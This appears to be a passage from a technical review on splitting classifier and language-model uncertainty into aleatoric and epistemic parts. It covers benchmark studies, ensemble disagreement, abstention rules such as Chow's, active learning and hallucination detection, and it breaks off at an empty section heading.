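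The researchers compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it, and the split behaved roughly as theory predicts. With ensembles of 50 networks, the epistemic estimate was lower with the full data on all six tasks, and the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. The researchers say more work is needed before anyone can compare the size of these estimates across datasets or use them to predict the benefit of collecting more data.

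Better predictions don't prove that the split is right, because the log loss depends only on the averaged probabilities. In the example with log-odds of 3 and −1, doubling c₂ moves the average prediction by 9 percentage points, but it raises the epistemic part from 0.41 to 0.83 bits and lowers the aleatoric part from 0.56 to 0.17. If every network outputs 50% for every patient, changing c₁ and c₂ has no effect, and JUCAL's estimate is purely aleatoric at both hospitals. Both constants are also chosen using held-out data that resembles the training set, so the c₂ that works best on digits may still be too small for a shirt.

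## Experiments that test whether the split works

A direct way to test the split is to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, then check whether only the matching estimate changes. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and adding random label errors should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

### Less data, noisier labels and a missing class

In *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, De Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024) ran both experiments, and a third in which they left one class out of training. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a small table of wine measurements, and recordings of brain activity from people imagining one of four movements.

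They used four methods to obtain several models: ensembles of ten networks, dropout, DropConnect (which switches off single weights instead of whole units) and Flipout (which learns a mean and a spread for each weight in a layer and draws weights at random). For each, they applied the entropy split and a version of Kendall and Gal's method, which adds noise to the scores before softmax. In this version, the aleatoric estimate is the entropy after adding noise with the variance that the networks predict, and the epistemic estimate is the entropy after adding noise with the variance of the scores across networks.

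In the data experiment, they trained on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the training set. In the noise experiment, they shuffled from 0% to 100% of the labels, in steps of ten percentage points. They then measured how strongly accuracy correlated with confidence, meaning the negative of each average uncertainty estimate. The table shows the correlations for ensembles on CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Estimate | Ideal | Entropy split | Noisy scores |
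|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Aleatoric | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| More data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Label noise | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Label noise | Epistemic | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The correlation of −0.90 means that the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, although the images and their labels became no more ambiguous. The same happened with dropout and DropConnect. Flipout was the exception, with a weak correlation of 0.13 under the entropy split.

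Even an ideal learner's aleatoric estimate can drift somewhat as it sees more data. The estimate for the stranger's coin rises if the tosses show that the coin is fair, and falls if they show that it is heavily biased. CIFAR-10's labels contain little real ambiguity, so they resemble heavily biased coins, and more data should have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged.

Wimmer and colleagues had seen the estimate fall on CIFAR-10. The length of training probably explains the difference. De Jong and colleagues found that networks underfit small training sets, which raises the aleatoric estimate, so they made the number of passes through the data inversely proportional to its size. With 1% of the data, a network makes 10,000 passes instead of 100, enough to fit nearly every label with high confidence. If the direction of the change depends on how long the networks train, the estimate doesn't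 measure a property of the labels alone.

The noisy-score method failed the noise experiment because its epistemic estimate rose almost exactly in step with the error rate. The formula makes this likely. If all the networks agree on a probability of 50%, the variance between them is zero, but softmax still gives 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The epistemic estimate is therefore 1 bit when it should be zero.

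The entropy split did better, with a correlation of 0.31. The ideal of zero is slightly too strict, because noisy labels make the class boundary harder to learn, as they did for the bell curves. Correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the change, so an epistemic estimate that rises from 0.010 to 0.011 bits in step with the error rate gets the same correlation as one that rises to 0.9 bits.

In the third experiment, de Jong and colleagues left out each class in turn and measured how well each estimate separated it from the familiar classes. With ensembles and the entropy split on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.689 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.701 for the epistemic one, where 0.5 is chance. On the wines, the aleatoric estimate did better, with 0.981 against 0.952. On the brain recordings, neither estimate did much better than chance.

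De Jong and colleagues had expected the aleatoric estimate to score about 0.5, since a network learns nothing about the ambiguity of a class missing from its training data. But the estimate can be meaningless for such a class without being random. If a network that was never trained on trucks splits its probability for a truck between car and ship, its output has high entropy, and the formula counts that as aleatoric. They suspect feature collapse, so they left this experiment out of their overall score.

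### The Disentanglement Error

The overall score, the Disentanglement Error, combines the gaps between the four correlations and their ideal values. The printed formula adds the gaps, but the published values match their average. For the entropy split in the table, the gaps are 0.90, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.31, which average 0.33, close to the published 0.350. More than two thirds of the error comes from the 0.90 gap, which arises because the aleatoric estimate rises with more data.

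A perfect method would score 0. Ensembles with the entropy split had the best average score over the four datasets, at 0.409. Flipout averaged 0.437, and the uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. The noisy-score versions scored between 0.507 and 0.729.

A method can get a Disentanglement Error of 0.5 without splitting uncertainty at all. Suppose it reports the same number as both its aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and that number's correlation with accuracy is r, between 0 and 1. In each experiment, one gap is then r and the other is 1 − r, so the gaps average 0.5. The best average score, 0.409, is only modestly better, and every method scored worse than 0.5 on the brain recordings.

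The score also measures performance over whole datasets, not on single inputs. A method could give every test image the same aleatoric and epistemic estimates and still score 0, provided those estimates changed correctly from one training run to the next. Such a method would be useless for deciding which scan to send to a doctor. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for experiments that manipulate the uncertainty of individual inputs.

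One of their artificial examples shows how the split can fail at that level. Two classes overlap very little at the left end of the data and a lot at the right end. The epistemic estimate should rise beyond both ends, but with dropout it rose only beyond the left. With two classes, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in the entropy split can add up to at most 1 bit, so a high aleatoric estimate leaves little room for an epistemic one.

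### Two estimates that rank images alike

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, looked at single images instead. They tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet. The methods included ensembles, dropout, evidential networks, feature density and an ordinary network for comparison. Twelve of them produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy split applies to them.

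For these twelve methods, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10, so sorting the images by either estimate would usually give a similar order. Adding corrupted images, such as blurred ones, hardly lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

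They then compared all the methods on 13 tasks and allowed each method its best-performing score, whatever its name. No method won everywhere.

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance was best |
| Ranking images by annotators' disagreement | Almost all methods had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Predicting which answers are wrong | Evidential networks were best, but with lower accuracy |
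| Calibration | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation did well |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class. It won in large part because it was the only method trained on corrupted images of the same severity, and it lost its lead at the next level of severity. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also relies on feature density but had no such training, came last with an AUC of 0.675.

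Mucsányi and colleagues see promise in combining specialised scores. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to annotators' disagreement, and its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. If the true quantities are nearly unrelated, a good split must have a low correlation, but a low correlation doesn't show that the split is good, because a random number would have an even lower one.

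On ImageNet, the aleatoric part of the entropy split almost always detected corrupted images better than the epistemic part did. De Jong and colleagues avoided such images because a blurred photograph can be both unfamiliar and more ambiguous, and a network may have learned from its training data that blur makes labels uncertain.

Results on small images also transfer poorly to larger ones. On nine of the 13 tasks, the correlation between the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5. De Jong and colleagues' image experiments used small networks and small images, so their ranking of methods may not hold for larger networks and images.

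### Do the two kinds really occur together?

High correlations would not be a flaw if the most ambiguous inputs were also the ones the learner knew least about. Mucsányi and colleagues partly accept this argument, because ImageNet has fewer examples in its ambiguous regions than in its clear ones, so a network has less to learn from there. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, they measured the correlation between annotators' disagreement about each image and the disagreement within each model's predictions. It was at most 0.45, far below 0.78.

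This comparison is weaker than it looks because annotators' votes are few and often tied, which lowers any correlation with them. Almost every method's best score for this purpose was only 0.37 to 0.46, so 0.45 is about as high as any estimate got. The true unavoidable correlation could be much higher.

Testing whether the split works requires data for which the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated new numerical outcomes from random functions with known noise. This let them calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would still be about the function after seeing the training data. Across 312 tasks, this remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with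 the true aleatoric uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore occur together, at least in these tasks. An ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true correlation. The correlation was 0.57 for an evidential network and 1.00 for one method based on boosted decision trees. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, measured against the ideal variance, the problem is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported.

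Their result doesn't show that the entropy split works, though, because all of their tasks involve predicting numbers. A network that predicts numbers can output a separate variance for the noise, with no upper limit, whereas a classifier's aleatoric and epistemic estimates come from the same class probabilities and share a maximum.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can have a realistic correlation with each other and still be inaccurate. Wizgall and colleagues compared the estimates from 17 methods with the true uncertainties and found rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The methods whose estimates were least entangled were not the most accurate. Two methods related to Gaussian processes, which are statistical models whose predictions become less certain away from the data, did best on both kinds of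 uncertainty.

They also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair substitute for such a comparison. They trained each method on white wines and used its epistemic estimate to pick out red ones. Red wines lie so far from white ones that distance alone gives an AUC of 0.98, and the methods ranked in much the same order as they had against the truth. But when they compared only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, an ensemble had the highest AUC, 0.666, and the two most accurate methods fell to 0.547 and 0.534. Which method does best on such a test depends on the kind of unfamiliar input researchers choose.

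### Larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied how disagreement changes as models grow, starting with groups of networks. In the earlier example, where half the networks output 95% and half output 5%, comparing single networks gives a mutual information of 0.71 bits. Comparing the averages of groups of ten gives only about 0.06 bits, because nearly every average is fairly close to 50%. The other 0.65 bits come from disagreement within the groups, which comparing averages can't detect. With infinitely large groups, the averages would not disagree at all.

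Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other about photographs of house numbers, and detection of these unfamiliar images slowly got worse.

Following an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and widened their layers by a factor of up to 64. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. All the networks had the same training images, so new data can't explain the fall. The wider networks were still slightly better at detecting the clothing. The ranking of inputs held, but a threshold in bits chosen for a small network would miss most of the unfamiliar inputs in a large one.

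Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already works like an ensemble, so an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. The layers of a wide network add up the contributions of many units, which may average out differences as a group of ten networks does.

Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which every set of starting weights leads to the same function under suitable conditions. The conditions matter, because Young's linear models keep disagreeing no matter how many weights they have. Christensen and colleagues' geometric limit on disagreement between confident models may also contribute.

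If the explanation is right, the hidden disagreement should be recoverable. Kirsch took one of the widest digit networks and, without changing its weights, selected ten subsets of them that were chosen to fit the training digits and overlap as little as possible. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the original width. However, their combined entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the single wide network. Their disagreement is also only weak evidence that the network contained an ensemble all along, because the procedure rewarded differences between the subsets.

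For large pretrained image models, Kirsch used a simpler method. These models usually average their features over the whole image before choosing a class. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each region, and these predictions can serve as an ensemble. With several such models, discarding the images whose regions disagreed most raised accuracy on the rest more than discarding the images with the highest entropy under the original model. Calibration got worse, and rescaling the original model's outputs removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". Regions can also disagree because one contains a dog and another a ball, and more training data wouldn't change that disagreement.

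### Errors that every network shares

Even a large disagreement may capture only part of a learner's epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) list five sources of such uncertainty.

| Source | Where it comes from | Does ensemble disagreement capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | A model family too narrow to contain the truth | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and training methods that favour smooth solutions | No |
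| Data uncertainty | Another sample would have given a different model | No, if all networks share one training set |
| Procedural uncertainty | Random starting weights and the order of the examples | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | New inputs come from a different population | Not reliably |

Approximation error and estimation bias are systematic, so every network in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Such a mistake doesn't just go missing from the epistemic estimate. It turns up in the aleatoric one. When a network predicts a number and a variance, as in Kendall and Gal's method, the variance it learns is on average

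(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x),

where f is the true average outcome, f̂ is the network's prediction and σ² is the true noise. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26, and 96% of what it reports as noise is its own error.

The same thing happens in classification. In the earlier example of a disease with both high and low readings, η is 10% for middle readings and 90% for the outer ones. A model whose output can step up or down only once does best by merging the middle with one of the outer ranges and outputting 37% for both. At x = 0, every such model gives 37%, so their disagreement is zero and the aleatoric estimate is 0.95 bits, while the true value is 0.47 bits. A developer relying on the entropy split would conclude that nothing could be improved, although a second cut-off would help.

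Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on artificial data with numerical outcomes. The true function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is simple but noisy on the right. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations on the left, counted them as noise and gave a low epistemic estimate there, even though its error was largest in that region.

One experiment measured the variation that an ordinary ensemble misses by drawing 20 separate training sets from the same source and training ten networks on each. With 100 examples per training set, the predictions of these 200 networks had an average variance of 0.041, compared with 0.007 for an ordinary ensemble. With 500 examples, the values were 0.013 and 0.004. Training each ensemble member on a random resample of a single dataset did not recover the missing variance, giving 0.006 with 100 examples and 0.003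 with 500.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This suits ensembles but not every method they compared. With 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave a variance of 4.2, about a hundred times too high. They attribute the high values from some Bayesian methods to the methods failing to learn the function at all.

Wizgall and colleagues object to using imaginary repeated samples as the standard. If a hospital's dataset happens to contain no patients over 80, the hospital wants to know how much uncertainty remains given that dataset, rather than the average across datasets it might have collected. Their standard is the extra error of the model in use, averaged over all the functions that are still plausible given the actual data. It equals the variance of those functions plus the squared distance between their average and the model's prediction.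 If the plausible functions at some input have an average of 5 and a variance of 1, and every network in an ensemble predicts 7, the extra error is 1 + 4 = 5, but the ensemble's estimate is 0 because its networks all agree.

They too found that methods miss shared error. For all 17 methods, the epistemic estimates tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than they tracked the full expected extra error.

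### Language models

Holding one kind of uncertainty fixed is harder with language models. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the sport. A common way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty is to collect several answers and measure how much they vary. But answers also vary when the question is clear and the model hasn't learned the answer, so the estimate can include epistemic uncertainty. The estimate can also be too low, since a model that always takes the question to be about football may give the same answer every time.

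The paper's alternative generates plausible interpretations of the question and measures uncertainty over them, without answering any. This detected ambiguous questions better and with less computation. It should reduce the leak but not eliminate it, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject to notice that a question about it is ambiguous.

*Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Scores based on the probabilities of the generated words worked well on familiar questions. Density scores and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true were more useful on unfamiliar ones. The study uses the familiar questions to test aleatoric uncertainty and the unfamiliar ones to test epistemic uncertainty, but a model can also lack the answer to a familiar kind of question. The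 results are therefore better evidence that different scores suit different questions, as Mucsányi and colleagues found for images, than that the scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty into three kinds instead of two: ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and the randomness with which a model picks each next word. Developers can switch off that randomness by making the model always pick the most probable word, so it fits neither of the usual categories well.

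### What each design can establish

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the amount of data or the label noise | Whether an average estimate responds to the right cause | Whether the estimate is right for a single input |
| Correlate the two estimates across inputs | Whether they rank inputs differently | Whether the true values are correlated too |
| Detect unseen classes or corrupted inputs | Whether a score is useful for that kind of input | Whether the score measures epistemic uncertainty |
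| Compare with annotators' votes | Whether the aleatoric estimate matches people's disagreement | How much of the mismatch comes from having few votes |
| Retrain on many separate samples | Which sources of variation a method misses | How much the actual sample leaves unknown |
| Generate outcomes from known functions | How wrong each estimate is at each input | Whether the result holds for real images and text |

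Generating outcomes from known functions is the most informative of these designs, but Wizgall and colleagues leave its extension to classification for future work. Haußmann and colleagues ran a simpler check, training a classifier on two overlapping clusters of points. Their ensembles roughly separated the overlap from the regions with little data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive way of sampling networks according to how well they fit the data and the prior assumptions, separated them most cleanly. A full benchmark would also need the true η and the ideal learner's remaining uncertainty at every input. Both are easy to calculate for two bell curves, but much harder for a distribution that resembles photographs.

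## Acting on the split in deployed classifiers

A hospital's classifier gives two scans a 55% chance of disease. One scan shows a common shadow that appears in 1,000 training scans, 550 of them from patients who were ill. The other shows a rare mark that appears nowhere in the training set. Doctors believe the mark is either a symptom, and 90% of patients with it are ill, or a harmless feature, and only 10% are. They put the chance that it is a symptom at 56%, so the average over the two possibilities is also about 55%.

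Both predictions have an entropy of 0.99 bits. For the shadow, nearly all of this entropy is aleatoric. For the mark, 0.52 bits are epistemic, and labels for a few patients with the mark would remove most of that epistemic part. The difference matters only if the hospital can do something other than answer immediately.

| Action | Scan with the shadow | Scan with the rare mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | Wrong 45% of the time | Wrong 45% of the time |
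| Abstain | Worthwhile if it costs less than 0.45 of an error | The same |
| Ask a doctor who sees the same scan | No help if the shadow is the only clue | Helps if the doctor knows what the mark means |
| Label more scans of the same kind | No help | Lowers the error to 10% |
| Take another measurement | Helps if it adds information | Helps if it adds information |

If a single confidence score is right, the hospital can use it to choose between accepting a prediction and abstaining, but not to decide what to do after abstaining.

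### Chow's rule on the bell curves

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces the study of when a classifier should abstain to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and abstaining incurs a loss of c. Predicting the most probable class has an expected loss of 1 − maxₖ ηₖ(x), so the classifier minimizes expected loss by abstaining whenever the highest class probability, maxₖ ηₖ(x), is below 1 − c.

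With c = 0.2, the classifier abstains when its top class has a probability below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to point out that the rule doesn't need the full class posterior. For example, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both are above 80%.

For the two bell curves, η(x) reaches 80% at x = 0.69 and falls to 20% at −0.69. The classifier therefore abstains on the 33% of patients between these points. Its error rate on the rest is 6.8%, compared with 15.9% when it answers every time.

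| Cost of abstaining | Share of patients abstained on | Error rate on the rest | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 6.8% | 0.112 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9.7% | 0.139 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 15.9% | 0.159 |

Splitting the uncertainty can't improve on this rule if the posterior is correct and the loss from abstaining is fixed, because the expected loss from answering depends only on the probability of being wrong.

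### Who takes the difficult cases

The fixed cost of abstaining assumes that whoever handles the case next can do better than the classifier. If the classifier had answered for the 33% of patients it abstained on, it would have been wrong about 34% of them. A doctor who sees only the same blood measurement can't do better, because R* limits any decision based on that measurement, whether a person or a program makes it. Referring these patients to that doctor would bring the overall error rate back to 15.9% at best, and the hospital would also pay for the doctor's time.

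Suppose the doctor orders the second blood measurement from the earlier example for the referred patients. The error rate among them falls from 34% to 14%, and the overall error rate falls to 9.3%. Giving everyone the second test would lower the overall rate to 7.9%, so the hospital gets most of the benefit by testing a third of its patients.

The penalty for abstaining should therefore include the mistakes the next person will make. A penalty of 0.2 is reasonable if referral leads to new information, but too low if the doctor sees only what the classifier saw. For an input like the scan with the rare mark, a doctor who has seen the mark before might do better than the classifier even without a new measurement.

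### When the estimated posterior is wrong

Chow's rule needs the true posterior, but a deployed classifier has only an estimate. Suppose the classifier for the bell curves is overconfident and gives log-odds of 4x when the true log-odds are 2x. It then abstains on only 17% of patients, and its error rate on the rest is 10.7% instead of 6.8%. Recalibrating it on held-out patients would correct this. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* mentions a proposal from 2000 to replace the single threshold with several when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

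Errors far from the training data are harder to correct. Suppose a faulty machine reports x = 5 for every patient, ill or not. The classifier extrapolates its curve and gives a 99.995% chance of disease. Chow's rule accepts this prediction, although it is wrong for half the patients. Recalibration on ordinary patients would not reveal the problem, because almost none of them have readings near 5.

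*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs problems in which Chow's rule fails completely. In one, it wrongly rejects every input. In another, it accepts every input when the best policy would reject them all. The paper's alternative uses two estimates for each input: the classifier's confidence s(x), and the ratio r(x) of the input's density in the familiar population to its density in the unfamiliar one. The classifier abstains if

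(1 − a − b) × (1 − s(x)) + b/r(x) > a,

where a is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and b is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. The left side is large if the classifier lacks confidence or the input looks unfamiliar.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an input with 99% confidence and a density ratio of 100 scores 0.009, so the classifier answers. If the same confidence comes with a ratio of 1/5, the score is 1.5 and the classifier abstains. This example supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty, since no threshold on confidence alone could treat these inputs differently. But estimating r(x) requires an idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, which a hospital that has never seen the faulty machine may not have.

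### Limits on each kind of error

Hospitals may find it easier to set limits on error rates than to choose a penalty for abstaining. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study how to abstain as rarely as possible while keeping each class's error rate below a chosen limit. Their method learns one region of inputs that are plausible for positives and another for negatives, and the classifier abstains where the two regions overlap.

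For the bell curves with both limits at 5%, the positive region starts at −0.64, because only 5% of positives lie below that, and the negative region ends at 0.64. The classifier abstains where the two regions overlap, which covers 31% of patients. The limits apply to all patients in a class, including those the classifier abstains on, so the error rate among patients who get an answer is higher, at 7.3%.

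In practice, the regions have to be estimated from data. Kalan and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the classifier's unnecessary abstention is at most of order √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures the flexibility of the family of rules. Four times as much data therefore halves this bound. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. The basic method can exceed the error limits by a margin that shrinks with more data. A randomised version meets both limits on average by occasionally replacing a class's region with one that covers every input.

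They compared neural networks trained this way with an older method from 2014, with both limits at 5%.

| Task | Abstention, older method | Abstention, new method | Errors in the two classes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders | 35% | 26% | 4.7% and 5.4% |
| Telescope signals | 60% | 43% | 4.2% and 4.9% |
| Speech sounds | 56% | 45% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Motor faults | 28% | 2% | 4.4% and 5.4% |

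The networks met the limits approximately, with some errors slightly above 5%. The results for spinal disorders are also imprecise, since each test set had only 93 patients. The method doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Its guarantees cover only patients from the population that supplied the labelled examples, so they would not protect the hospital from the faulty machine.

### Choosing which examples to label

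Active learning lets a program choose which examples people should label. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, repeatedly requests a label for the input with the most uncertain prediction, adds the labeled example to the training set and retrains the model. With two classes, this means choosing the input whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on class overlap. At the hospital, the scans with the shadow and the scans with the rare mark both have a score of 55%, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. If the 1,000 patients with the shadow had split 500 to 500, the program would always choose more scans with the shadow and never one with the mark, because the predicted probability for the shadow would stay close to 50% however many labels it collected.

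Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, therefore propose selecting inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone. For each class, they look for a value of η that fits the nearby labels well and also strongly favours that class. In symbols, the support for the positive class is the highest value, over all η, of

min(relative likelihood of η, 2η − 1),

where the relative likelihood is 1 for the best-fitting η. The support for the negative class uses 1 − 2η instead. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger.

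| Labels near the input | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 500 positive, 500 negative | 0.07 | 0.93 |

All three rows would give a 50% prediction, but the program would choose the input with no labels nearby. Unlike mutual information, this score takes its highest possible value under complete ignorance. Nguyen and colleagues call their experimental results promising.

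The better-known method is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which selects the input with the highest mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy split, to label next. Here it selects the scan with the rare mark, whose mutual information is 0.52 bits. The scan with the shadow has less than 0.001 bits, because one more label would hardly change an estimate based on 1,000.

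In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues report active learning experiments in which choosing examples by BALD, the epistemic part of the split, produced more accurate models than choosing them by total entropy. This happened even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The researchers suggest that BALD works because it approximates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Active learning adds a few labels at a time, so this short-run gain matters more than what unlimited data would achieve.

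Learning about parameters is not always useful, though. BALD would select cases with the rare mark for labeling even if no future patient were likely to have it. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that choosing labels for their effect on the predictions of interest can work even better.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision rather than from two kinds of uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that currently looks best. Entropy and variance are again special cases, for log loss and squared error, and the definition also covers practical choices such as whether to refer a patient.

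At the hospital, the possible actions are to answer "ill", to answer "healthy" or to refer the patient at a cost of 0.2. For a predicted probability p, the uncertainty is therefore

h(p) = min(p, 1 − p, 0.2).

At 55%, the best action is referral, so h is 0.2 for both scans. The reducible part is how much new data should lower h on average. More labels for the shadow would leave its probability near 55% and h at 0.2, so its reducible uncertainty is practically zero. Enough labels for the mark would move its probability to 90% or 10%. The hospital could then answer without a referral, and h would fall to 0.1.

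The definition also gives a value for a single label. If the first labelled patient with the mark is ill, the probability for the next one rises to 84% and h falls to 0.16. If the first is healthy, the probability falls to 20% and h stays at 0.2. The average h is 0.18, so the first label prevents an average of 0.02 errors for each later patient with the mark. The hospital can compare that benefit with the price of the label.

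Mutual information can't provide this comparison. Suppose measuring another feature would show that a patient's chance of disease is either 90% or 99%, with equal probability. The mutual information is 0.03 bits, but the best answer is "ill" in both cases, so measuring the feature has no value for this decision. It might have value for a hospital that also used the probabilities to choose a treatment, because that hospital would have a different loss function.

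A definition that refers to "new data" must also specify where the data will come from. If the plan were to label only scans with the shadow, the uncertainty about the mark would not be reducible. Stating the plan avoids the contradiction that Young found in definitions that say only "more data".

Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because researchers use them for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of a model's predictions, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. These can all differ, for example when the model family is too narrow. "Epistemic" has meant feature density, mutual information and variance, which don't have the same units.

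Their account is clearer, but the hospital still has to use its current model to predict what new labels will show before buying them. The value of 0.02 depends on the belief that the mark means either 90% or 10%. If the true figure is 55%, the labels won't make referral unnecessary. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a realistic amount of new data instead of an infinite amount, and checking models against outside evidence.

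### Three reasons for different answers

Developers often try to detect false answers from language models by setting a threshold on a single uncertainty score, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Many of these scores measure how much a model's responses vary when it answers the same question several times. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, distinguish three reasons for this variation, each calling for a different response from developers.

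| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A clear question about an obscure fact | Look it up or abstain |
| Several correct answers | A request to name a desert animal | Give any of them |
| Ambiguous question | A question about "the president" with no country or year | Ask what the user means |

A request to name a desert animal has high aleatoric uncertainty because people would give different answers, but the model can answer it safely. Dividing uncertainty only into aleatoric and epistemic would put this request in the same category as an ambiguous question, even though only the ambiguous question needs clarification.

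The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one for each cause, and tested 16 uncertainty scores on five language models. They measured how well each score ranked bad answers above good ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. The best score reached 0.64 when missing knowledge was the only cause, and the best on all three question types together reached 0.43. Every score ranked answers less well when the researchers added either of the other causes. The score based on asking the model to state its confidence fell furthest, from 0.61 to 0.26, on questions with several correct answers. These results show the weakness of a single score, but the study didn't test whether splitting the uncertainty would do better.

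Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, did include the epistemic part of the entropy split, using three different language models as the ensemble. They explain that such scores look good on standard tests because each question has one correct answer, so high entropy guarantees a large error. For example, if there are two possible answers and the output has an entropy of 0.99 bits, neither answer has a probability above 56%, so the correct answer is at least 44 percentage points short of the 100% it should have. When a question has several correct answers, a spread-out prediction may be exactly right, so high entropy no longer guarantees an error.

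To test this, they counted how often each correct answer appears in Wikipedia with the question's subject, and treated each answer's share of the counts as its true probability. They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answers from these shares. The table shows how often each score ranked two questions in the right order, where 0.5 is chance.

| Questions | Ensemble's mutual information | Entropy of one model's answers |
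|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.85–0.87 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Several correct answers (MAQA*) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA*) | 0.58–0.60 | 0.57–0.67 |

The split did no better than the single score on questions with several possible answers, where it should have helped most. However, the Wikipedia shares are a questionable standard. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and the shares are 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a divergence of 2.75 bits, even though all three answers are correct. The scores may still find wrong answers, since the results show only that they don't track differences from these shares.

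In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then combined their outputs according to the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. A high uncertainty score can therefore count for more on a clear question than on an ambiguous one. Compared with using a single uncertainty score alone, this improved error prediction for all six scores they tried, and for some by more than 0.10 on the same scale from 0 to 1. But the method learned to recognise ambiguity from labelled questions, so its success doesn't support splits calculated from a model's outputs alone.

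### Asking before answering

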